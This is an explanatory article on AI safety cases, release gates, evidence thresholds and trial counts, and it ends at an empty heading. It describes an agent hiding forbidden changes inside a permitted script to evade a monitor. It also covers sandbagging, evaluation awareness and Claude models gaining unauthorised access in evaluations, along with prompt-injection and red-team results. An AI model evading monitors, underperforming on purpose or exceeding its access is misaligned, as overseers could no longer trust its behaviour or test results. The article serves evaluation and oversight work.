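# Safety cases, release gates and evidence thresholds for frontier AI

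## What safety cases and release gates are

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. A release gate is a decision point that a model or system passes only if it meets conditions its developer or regulator set beforehand. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and air traffic services have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, where the usual decision is whether to release a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. Much of the evidence for such a decision comes from tests, and a test with a good result can leave too thin a record for anyone to work out later what the result meant. The people deciding at a gate therefore have to judge whether the result is good enough and, separately,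 whether the evidence for it is reliable enough.

### Evaluations, harnesses and traces

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. In the simplest kind, a tester asks a model a question and grades the answer. Evaluating an agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, is more complex. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names the parts of such an evaluation. A task is a single test with its own inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the evaluation and records what happened. The agent harness is separate software that lets a model act as an agent. The two are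 easy to confuse because a test of an agent always tests the model and its agent harness together.

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, results and errors in one run, while the outcome is the state of things when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its trace with a message saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A score can also mislead when read without its trace. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for.

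How much an assessor can learn from a trace depends on what the harness saved. A raw record is the trace exactly as the system emitted it. An instrumented record adds information that an assessor will want, such as the exact model version, the identity of the scorer and the scores from a monitor (a person or program that checks a system's actions or reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour).

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that proposes software changes for customers' engineers to apply. The company now wants to give the agent write access to customers' systems, so that it can edit files, run commands and restart servers itself. Anthropic's guide outlines an evaluation for this kind of agent. The agent must fix a login flaw that lets people in with an empty password. Graders then test the fix, look in the security log for a blocked attempt, and check that the agent read the relevant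 files and ran the tests. An agent could pass all of these checks and still be a poor candidate for write access, because they measure skill and don't show what it does when the quickest fix involves a file it has no permission to touch. The company needs a different evaluation to test that behavior, and an argument that the evidence justifies giving the agent write access.

### The four components of a safety case

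In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They presume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. An objective can be a number. In their sketch of a safety case for a current model, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million. An objective can also be a comparison, such as that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for AI to settle for broad, qualitative objectives or indirect ones. The company with the coding agent might aim to show that the agent does customers no more damage than their own engineers do with the same access.

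Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence supports each claim. For the coding agent, there might be three claims: it seldom attempts a change outside its task, the permission system and a monitor stop nearly all the attempts it does make, and customers can undo the few that get through. A reviewer has to check that these claims together imply the objective, and then that the evidence supports each one. Developers can use other types of argument, for instance that a system lacks the ability to do serious harm at all. The argument is the easiest component to skip. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published framework that supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack with test evidence alone, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

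The evidence consists of observable facts. These can be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or documents such as an incident response plan.

Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. It specifies the system, its safeguards, who has access, and which later changes require a new case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case. The coding agent's case might cover one model version, with write access to code repositories but not to payment records, under one named monitor. If the company replaces the monitor or gives the agent access to the payment records, the case no longer applies.

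A safety case must explain why a particular system is safe enough, so test reports or a checklist of the good practices a developer followed are not sufficient on their own. It is narrower than a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing the risks from all its frontier models. Whoever writes the case must justify the framework's assumptions and show that the company kept to them.

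### Where the method comes from

Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, and Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) describes how disasters spread them to other industries. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974. The Seveso disaster in Italy two years later led to a European directive, under which British manufacturers had to assess the major hazards of their sites in a written report. In 1988, 167 men died on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The Cullen inquiry endorsed safety cases for the offshore industry, and HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the regulations put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law. In each of these industries the operator, who knows the installation best, must demonstrate that it has identified the relevant risks and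 reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and an independent regulator may prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. In European air traffic management, Eurocontrol distinguishes a case for the safety of a continuing service from a case for a change to the system. The nuclear version is the closest to a release gate. *Safety cases*, the current guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that a project should have an adequate safety case before it moves to its next stage, so that nobody starts construction, for example, without good reason to trust the structure and layout.

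Engineers in these industries build up a safety case from the first design through to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have concentrated on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one step among many. The objection applies to the coding agent, because a company that trained it to finish tasks by any means would have a weak safety case however well the final tests went. The method is also disputed in the industries that already use it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although practitioners mostly consider it effective, and that critics accuse it of giving false assurance. In June 2026 ONR replaced two older guides with a single simpler one. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove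 complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim was to make safety cases practical working documents again, after operators had come to write them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

### Capability, safeguard and evidence-sufficiency thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it must apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard threshold is the level of protection that those safeguards must demonstrably reach before release. A 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, shows how the two fit into one promise. If a model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, then the developer may deploy it only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice. The "if" clause contains the capability threshold,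 which the primer terms a tripwire, and the "then" clause contains the safeguard threshold. (Developers set their own versions of both.)

An evidence-sufficiency threshold sets the minimum quality and completeness that evidence must have before a result may count in a decision. It covers the quality of the tests, which neither clause addresses.

The company might set all three thresholds for the coding agent. The agent crosses the capability threshold if it bypasses a customer's ordinary permission settings in at least 10 of 100 trials. If it does so in 35, the company can still consider release but must add a monitor and tighter permissions. The safeguard threshold requires these to stop at least 294 of 300 unauthorised writes that testers deliberately provoke. The evidence-sufficiency threshold requires the record of every run to include the exact model version, each tool call and its result,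 the permission system's decision, the monitor's score and the scorer's identity.

Suppose testers report that the safeguards succeeded in 299 of 300 runs, but the test harness saved only a task number and the words "no damage" for each run. The record would look the same whether the permission system refused the write, the agent never tried it, or the test server crashed first. It also contains no version number, so nobody can confirm that the tested model is the one the company is about to release. The score easily clears the safeguard threshold, but the gate stays shut because the record fails the evidence-sufficiency threshold, even though there is no evidence that the safeguards are bad.

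In another scenario, the harness keeps everything on the list, but the safeguards stop only 240 of the 300 writes. Reviewers can examine each of the 60 failures, and they find that in most of them the agent had hidden the forbidden change inside a permitted script, which the monitor never read. The gate still stays shut because the result is bad, even though the evidence is excellent. The company must now repair the monitor, whereas before it only had to repair its logging and rerun the test. A bad score with a thin record would be harder to act on, because the test itself might be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

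*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) calls a result "load-bearing" only if its surviving record is enough to reconstruct the decision that the safety claim is about. Solozobov scored four inputs that looked the same on the surface, and the sufficiency of their evidence ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results that look alike can therefore rest on very unequal evidence, though four inputs from existing public and bundled traces cannot show how common thin records are.

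Sufficiency also depends on what one wants to prove. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on checking the evidence in agent evaluations, gives an exact definition. Write $x$ and $y$ for two complete runs, $r(x)$ for what the record retains of run $x$, and $c(x)$ for the truth or falsity of the claim in that run. The record is sufficient for the claim if and only if, whichever two runs one picks,

$$r(x) = r(y) \;\text{ implies }\; c(x) = c(y)$$

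For a record to be sufficient evidence for a claim, the claim must be either true of every run that leaves that record or false of every one. The line "no damage", if accurate, is sufficient for the claim that the server was intact when the run ended. It is insufficient for the claim that the safeguards stopped the agent, because the same line appears whether a write was refused or the agent never attempted one, and the claim is true only in the first case. Under this scheme, a checker that lacks the necessary evidence must reject the claim or abstain, and may not rely on the reported score instead.

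Even 300 perfect records don't prove that every run was included, because the company might have run 400 attempts and kept the best 300. *ClaimReceipt* treats this as a separate question of coverage, which no single record can settle. To establish coverage, the testers need a list of the expected runs, drawn up before anyone sees the outcomes.

### The working parts of a gate

A gate has six working parts, in this order:

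1. The claim is the statement on which the release depends, in a form that evidence could refute. For the coding agent it might be that the safeguards stop nearly all unauthorised writes.
2. The argument explains why a test result bears on the claim. Writes that testers provoke can stand in for real ones only if the agent behaves in the test as it would on a customer's system. A fact that, if true, would remove the support a piece of evidence gives to a claim is a defeater; here it might be that the agent had recognised the test and was on its best behaviour.
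3. The threshold turns "nearly all" into a number, 294 of 300, before anyone has seen a result.
4. The record is everything the harness kept from the runs, together with the list of runs that the testers planned.
5. The sufficiency check compares the record with the evidence-sufficiency threshold. Solozobov proposes an Evidence Sufficiency Card for this step, a machine-readable summary of which evidence a trace contains and which it lacks. A missing or partial item that keeps the record from the highest sufficiency verdict is a blocking gap.
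6. The decision rule turns the result and the sufficiency verdict into an action, such as release, refusal or another round of tests. Under a fail-closed rule, missing or unreadable evidence blocks release.

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The reviewer is the natural choice to carry out the sufficiency check, preferably before looking at the score. A reviewer who already knows that the safeguards stopped 299 of 300 writes will find it harder to send the work back over a missing version number.

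## How an evaluation result becomes a reason to release

A test score records what happened in certain runs on certain tasks, while a release decision concerns future users and systems that nobody has tested. A developer has to make several inferences to use the score to justify a release, and can't tell from a good score when one of them is wrong.

### From a task to a conclusion about risk

Suppose the company with the coding agent builds a copy of a customer's system and tells the agent to change a protected file. In 100 trials, the agent gets past the ordinary permission settings twice. This is below the capability threshold of 10, so the company would like to conclude that it can safely grant write access.

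Using an evaluation result as a reason to release a model first assumes that the task measures the harm of concern, a property that researchers call construct validity. Counts of refusals often lack it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports its main example, a model that refuses every question about suicide. That model does well on a count of refusals but leaves a person in crisis without help. The choice of measure can change the verdict on the same conversations. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studies an online marketplace scam in which a seller collects a fee in advance. Eight of ten models would run the conversational part of the scam when asked, but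 the models did better when judged by whether the buyer was harmed.

Relying on the score also means assuming that the tasks work and the grader marks them correctly. Developers increasingly leave the marking to another language model. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warns such judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A judge may pass an answer because it includes a warning, even if it also includes harmful instructions.

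The company must assume that its testers brought out the agent's full ability before it can conclude from 2 successes in 100 that "the agent cannot reliably do this". If the testers had instead tested the agent's behaviour by letting it choose whether to touch the file, the company would have to assume that the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

The next step is to infer from the copied system to real ones. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. The coding agent's customers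 will have old servers, odd permission settings and jobs that run for days, and the company has to assume that none of these would change the result much.

The conclusion about risk also depends on how much damage a success would do, what level of damage is acceptable, which safeguards were switched on, and what risk remains. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) shows how much information can be lost at this step. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk for persuasion. In comparisons with articles and audio by humans, the voice results were in the low band, and the text results only "marginally" crossed into medium. A reader who sees only the label doesn't learn what the model was compared with or how narrow the margin was.

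### The system lacks the dangerous ability

A developer can argue from an evaluation result to a conclusion about risk in three ways: the system lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards prevent the harm, or the system will not use the ability harmfully. The 2 successes in 100 are evidence in an argument of the first kind, an inability argument, which the company might write out in full as follows.

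The safety case's top claim is that this version of the agent, which has write access to code repositories, will not do serious damage by getting past a customer's ordinary permission settings, because it cannot do so reliably.

1. The trials cover the realistic ways past the settings.
   - Argument: engineers who know the permission system can list the ways past it, so a test of every listed way is a fair test of the ability.
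   - Evidence: the engineers' list, matched to the trials.
   - Defeater: there is a way past that no engineer listed.
2. The agent fails even when it does its best.
   - Argument: the testers gave it more help than a customer would, so it will also fail with less.
   - Evidence: 2 successes in 100, with the best available prompts and tools and a variant of the model that does not refuse.
   - Defeater: the prompts were poor, the agent held back, or some of the tasks were impossible.
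3. Nothing likely to happen before the case expires will raise the rate to 10 in 100.
   - Argument: better prompts and tools have raised success rates gradually, and a new model version needs a new case.
   - Evidence: the gains that such improvements brought to the company's earlier agents.
   - Defeater: a new tool produces a sudden jump.
4. The few successes that remain will not add up to serious damage.
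   - Argument: engineers can undo a single unauthorised change before it spreads.
   - Evidence: the time they needed to find and reverse the two successful changes.
   - Defeater: the agent can try again and again.

The last defeater is serious. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 35 attempts and 87% after 100. An agent that can easily retry therefore has the ability for practical purposes. The company could have the permission system lock the agent out after three refusals, which would reduce the chance to about 6%. But a lockout is a safeguard, so the safety case would no longer rest on inability alone.

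Developers also argue that a new model lacks dangerous capabilities by comparing it with a stronger model they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison saves a good deal of work, but any weakness in the safety case for the stronger model also weakens the case for the new one.

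Inability arguments also weaken as models improve. Once models pass nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer show that they lack the capability it measures. A personal blog's commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research. Anthropic kept its risk rating in that area at "low", but with less confidence than before.

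### Safeguards prevent the harm

If the agent had succeeded in 35 trials, the company would have to show that the monitor and the permission system block the harmful actions the agent can take. It would need tests that deliberately provoke forbidden writes (the next section works through one such case), and evidence that the safeguards run continuously on every customer's system. It would also need to compare the same tasks with the safeguards on and off, because if they are always on, a low rate of damage might be due to the agent's own behavior rather than the safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic separates observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change made the difference.

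Results from tests run with safeguards in place describe the model and its safeguards together. According to Samadi, readers of public documents who see only these results may credit the model with safety that comes from the software around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives results both with and without safeguards for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent is processing.

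One defeater is an attacker who adapts. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection, which found that tests with ready-made attacks can produce false confidence because a real attacker tailors the attack to the defence. Even if the coding agent's monitor catches 300 scripted writes, the company knows little about whether it would catch a customer's employee who has spent a week learning what it misses.

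A safeguard can also work in testing but be missing in deployment. The blog commentary says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The rating didn't rise above "low". Finding the gap would have required checking where the classifiers were running, because tests of how well they recognise dangerous requests could not have revealed it.

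### The system will not use the ability harmfully

An argument about behaviour is the hardest of the three to support, because the evidence has to rule out bad conduct that might appear only rarely or only when the system is unobserved. Anthropic has attempted it several times. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It judged these two points insufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. Its case for Claude Opus 4.6, in the *Sabotage Risk Report*, has three claims: experience and training give little reason to expect a dangerous model, the alignment assessment (tests of whether a model's goals and conduct match what its developer intended) found no dangerous coherent goals, and the model could not have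 undermined that assessment.

By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight claims. One of them, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that "severe pervasive misalignment", meaning harmful goals that show up across most situations, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report gives four reasons. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it unlikely, while experiments with adversarially designed training and the training the models actually received each make it somewhat unlikely. Together, these reasons can support the stronger conclusion of "very unlikely" if they are independent. But Anthropic's good experience with earlier models may rest partly on the same kind of assessment, in which case a flaw in the method would weaken two of the four reasons at once.

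This reasoning also risks being circular. The company trusts its behavioural tests partly because the model is poor at deception, but it learns that from tests. Anthropic evidently saw the problem, because the pilot report has a section on whether deception could distort its picture of the model's abilities. Evidence from outside this circle helps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might behave when they assist with safety research inside a developer. Records of real conduct also help, and they can count against the developer. When Anthropic reviewed its old test transcripts for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

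### Weak elicitation and test recognition

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and weak elicitation threatens an inability argument more than any other. A low score may mean only that the testers gave up early, whereas a high score still shows that the model can do the task. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework tries to approximate what a determined adversary could extract by using high-capability settings, model variants that rarely refuse on safety grounds, and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since someone may find a better technique later.

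The coding agent's 98 failures need to be sorted into refusals and failed attempts. If the agent refused outright in 60 of them, those trials show reluctance but don't measure ability. The agent would then have succeeded in 2 of the 40 trials it attempted, or 5%, and 40 trials provide much weaker evidence of inability than 100.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible on tests of dangerous ability, either because a human told the model to do it or because the model chose to, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. A model would need to recognise the test to sandbag on its own initiative. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, is a problem even without sandbagging, since good behaviour prompted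 by signs of a test is not evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

In the marketplace study, researchers could read the model's reasoning in 934 conversations, and 90 of these, a little under 10%, contained signs that the model recognized the test. Two models, Opus and Kimi, accounted for 70 of the 90. The models that suspected a test were mostly the ones that declined to run the scam, so *I Do Intend to Deliver* says its safety results may be slightly inflated. The count can include only suspicions that appeared in the reasoning. An Anthropic audit with simulated deployments had the same limitation. The researchers chose their main cases from transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but judged this far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. In its August assessment, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often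 than it believes.

More realistic tests make an agent less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but it still may. If a tenth of the runs show signs of recognition, a reviewer can compare them with the rest. Equally good behavior in both groups makes the result somewhat stronger, though the agent could have recognized the test without saying so in either group.

### Faulty test items

In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix bugs in real software. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or roughly 16% of the whole set, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. OpenAI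 also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Scores are too high when a model has seen the problems before, and too low when the tests reject correct answers. A developer advertising its model would worry about the low scores, but at a release gate they endanger everyone else, because a capable system looks harmless when its task is impossible. The company can guard against this with little effort by having an engineer get past the permission settings in every task before the agent tries.

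Other errors are small. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after an improved detection method found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Three such answers accounted for the drop in the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. No sensible release gate would depend on a quarter of a percentage point, but Anthropic had to recheck the runs to establish that the error was this small.

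### Tests that stop after one prompt

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade the reply. Anthropic argues in its November paper that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In an example from the paper that Kumari recounts, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but the conversation as a whole reveals a romance scam. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can go differently each time. If any reply is inappropriate, the model fails the whole conversation. A model that gives nine good replies and then the scam script would therefore score zero, though it would score 90% if each reply were graded separately.

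The November paper gives advice from experience but no controlled comparison of the two kinds of test. The technology company Cisco has made such a comparison. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports the results for 15 models, based on 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against five of the models.

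| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resists single prompts slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 but does clearly worse in conversation. Nova Micro has the worst single-prompt result in the table but does far better in conversation than Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators therefore can't correct a single-prompt score by adding a fixed allowance. Settings also matter. Cisco found that switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut the conversational figure to 43.47%, so a result from one mode should not support a release in the other.

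Cisco, which sells security products that protect AI systems from outside the model, tested the models without the safeguards of a finished product. Its figures therefore reflect the models' own behaviour and provide little evidence about a well-defended service. Its proposed rule is still usable. The rule would require manual review before deployment for any model with a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two kinds of test. Eight of the 15 models would have needed that review.

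### The dispute over foundations

Even sound tests would not satisfy Feakins and colleagues, who think that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their central objection is that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because safety-critical industries have used them successfully, but that success does not support the AI version if it uses hardly any of those industries' techniques.

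In established practice, engineers first define the system and its setting and identify the events that could cause harm. They then assess and control each risk, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and write an argument that reflects this work. The profession uses the term "paper safety" for an argument assembled at the end to justify a decision already taken. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect risks at another. They think a careful organisation matters more as the system becomes more capable and harder to inspect, so they reject the suggestion that evidence about an organisation's culture and training practices matters only for weak systems.

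The case for looser and partial safety cases starts from the fact that nobody can yet list all the ways in which a new model might cause harm, whereas an aircraft engineer knows which stresses break a turbine blade. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Samadi describes it, Anthropic admits that it cannot specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Anthropic instead asks for analysis and arguments that make a strong case. A partial case can also be useful if it states its limits. The 2025 pilot report acknowledged that its general claims were insufficient, so readers knew why it also analysed individual routes to sabotage.

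The two sides are closer on flexibility than they seem. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, and they accept that existing tests and sketches could form important parts of a fuller evaluation. Their complaint about missing development work fits some later practice less well, such as the August 2026 assessment, which sets out its threat model before its claims and draws on evidence about how the models were trained. The complaint still applies to cases like the coding agent's inability tree, where all the evidence comes from tests of the finished agent or its predecessors.

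Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the standard is a "strong argument" and the company can change the policy whenever it likes, outsiders have to trust the company. A developer can reduce that dependence on trust even if it can't specify every test in advance. For example, the company with the coding agent could publish the limit of 10 successes in 100 before the first trial, but leave open which routes past the permission settings it will try, since its engineers will discover new ones as they work.

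## How a threshold is set and how much testing it takes

The company with the coding agent picked its limits, 10 successes in 100 trials and 294 blocked writes in 300, without deriving either from the damage it wants to prevent. To derive a limit, a developer needs a model that converts test results into expected harm. The developer also needs to know how many trials to run, because a system can meet almost any limit by luck in a small test.

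### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build such a model for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The assistant is too capable for an inability argument, so its developer argues that safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a limit, T. The reason to build this kind of model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that developers who can set thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness can make transparent decisions about deployment.

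The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would make, and the developer pays a red team to defeat the safeguards and get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards, and plots requests fulfilled against time spent for each red-teamer. Red-teamers must be more skilled than the novices they stand in for. They must also earn more when they succeed and own no shares in the developer, because a half-hearted red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

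Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer handles them separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds to their recorded time, based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The combined curve then goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. The model has these inputs:

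- $a$, the expected number of misuse attempts a year, and $D$, the expected damage from each success
- $f_T(t)$, the distribution of the time $t$ that novices will invest in an attempt
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards
- $Q$, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards
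- $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards

Only $E(r)$ comes from the red team. Experts estimate everything else, with help from capability evaluations for $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$. Safeguards enter the model as lost time. An attacker who makes $r$ requests now needs $r/Q + E(r)$ days to reach the chance of success that $r/Q$ days would have given without safeguards:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

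The yearly risk $R$ in each scenario is the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success, and the uplift $U$ is the difference between two scenarios:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

(The printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, evidently a slip, since the definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.)

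The figures in this example are invented. Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year at a type of computer attack that causes $50 million of damage each time it succeeds. Half of the attackers will spend 60 days on an attempt and the other half 180. Without safeguards they would make two requests a day, but the red team needed an extra day per request to evade the safeguards. An attacker with 180 days can therefore make 120 requests, with 60 days of work and 120 days of evasion, and succeeds as often as someone who has 60 days with the unprotected assistant. An attacker with 60 days gets the equivalent of 20 days with the unprotected assistant.

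| Scenario | Success in 60 days | Success in 180 days | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | $3 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | $30 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | $6 million |

The uplift is $27 million a year without safeguards and $3 million with them. If T is $5 million, the developer may release the assistant with its safeguards on. But if the experts had guessed 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the uplift with safeguards would be $6 million, and the developer could not release the assistant even with the same test results.

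### The weakest assumptions in the model

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of effort. The developer keeps testing after release and gives itself one month to correct a deployment once the estimated risk is on course to pass the limit, T. To check that a month is short enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass T because novices need time to make use of the new access. The one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three-month result depends on the example's parameters.

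The uplift model has six assumptions, "some of which are false", though Clymer and colleagues think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The weakest may be that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that makes an attack look feasible could also attract people who would never have tried, but the model holds the number of attempts fixed. It also treats attempts as independent, although one jailbreak posted online would help many attackers. Finally, it assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards block them, whereas a real attacker would look for requests that still get through.

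The argument fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, since the developer could not react in time. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but prefer it to having no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every estimate cautious will be "crying wolf". The model is most useful for showing which guess a release depends on. In the invented example, that guess was the number of attackers, and more red-teaming would not have made it more certain.

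Later work tries to handle the guesses more systematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without AI, asks experts how benchmark scores translate into help for an attacker, and runs many simulations with values drawn from their answers. This produces a distribution of possible risks, so a developer can compare its upper end with the limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyberattack, which include AI's effects on the number of attackers, their chance of success and the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that all thresholds for misuse should be stated as expected harm, which would allow direct comparison between companies.

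### How many clean trials a limit requires

Once a developer has a limit on a failure rate, the amount of testing follows from a short calculation. Suppose the coding agent makes an unauthorised change with probability $p$ on any given task, and the company runs $n$ independent trials. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the company can rule out every rate at which the run had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

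$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The shortcut statisticians call the rule of three uses a 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 clean trials. A claim of below 0.1% requires 2,995, and each further tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires about ten times as many trials.

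Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by trial and error, calculates that number for a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Meeting this standard takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The same method applies to the coding agent. If the safeguards stop 294 of 300 provoked writes, their observed failure rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound on their true failure rate is 3.9%. To claim a rate below 2% at the same confidence level, the company can tolerate only one failure in 300. The agent itself got past the permission settings in 2 of 100 trials, which gives an upper bound of 6.2%, below the 10% threshold. But if the agent refused in 60 of those trials, only 40 were genuine attempts. The same 2 successes then give an upper bound of 14.9%, and the inability claim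 fails.

### False passes and false blocks

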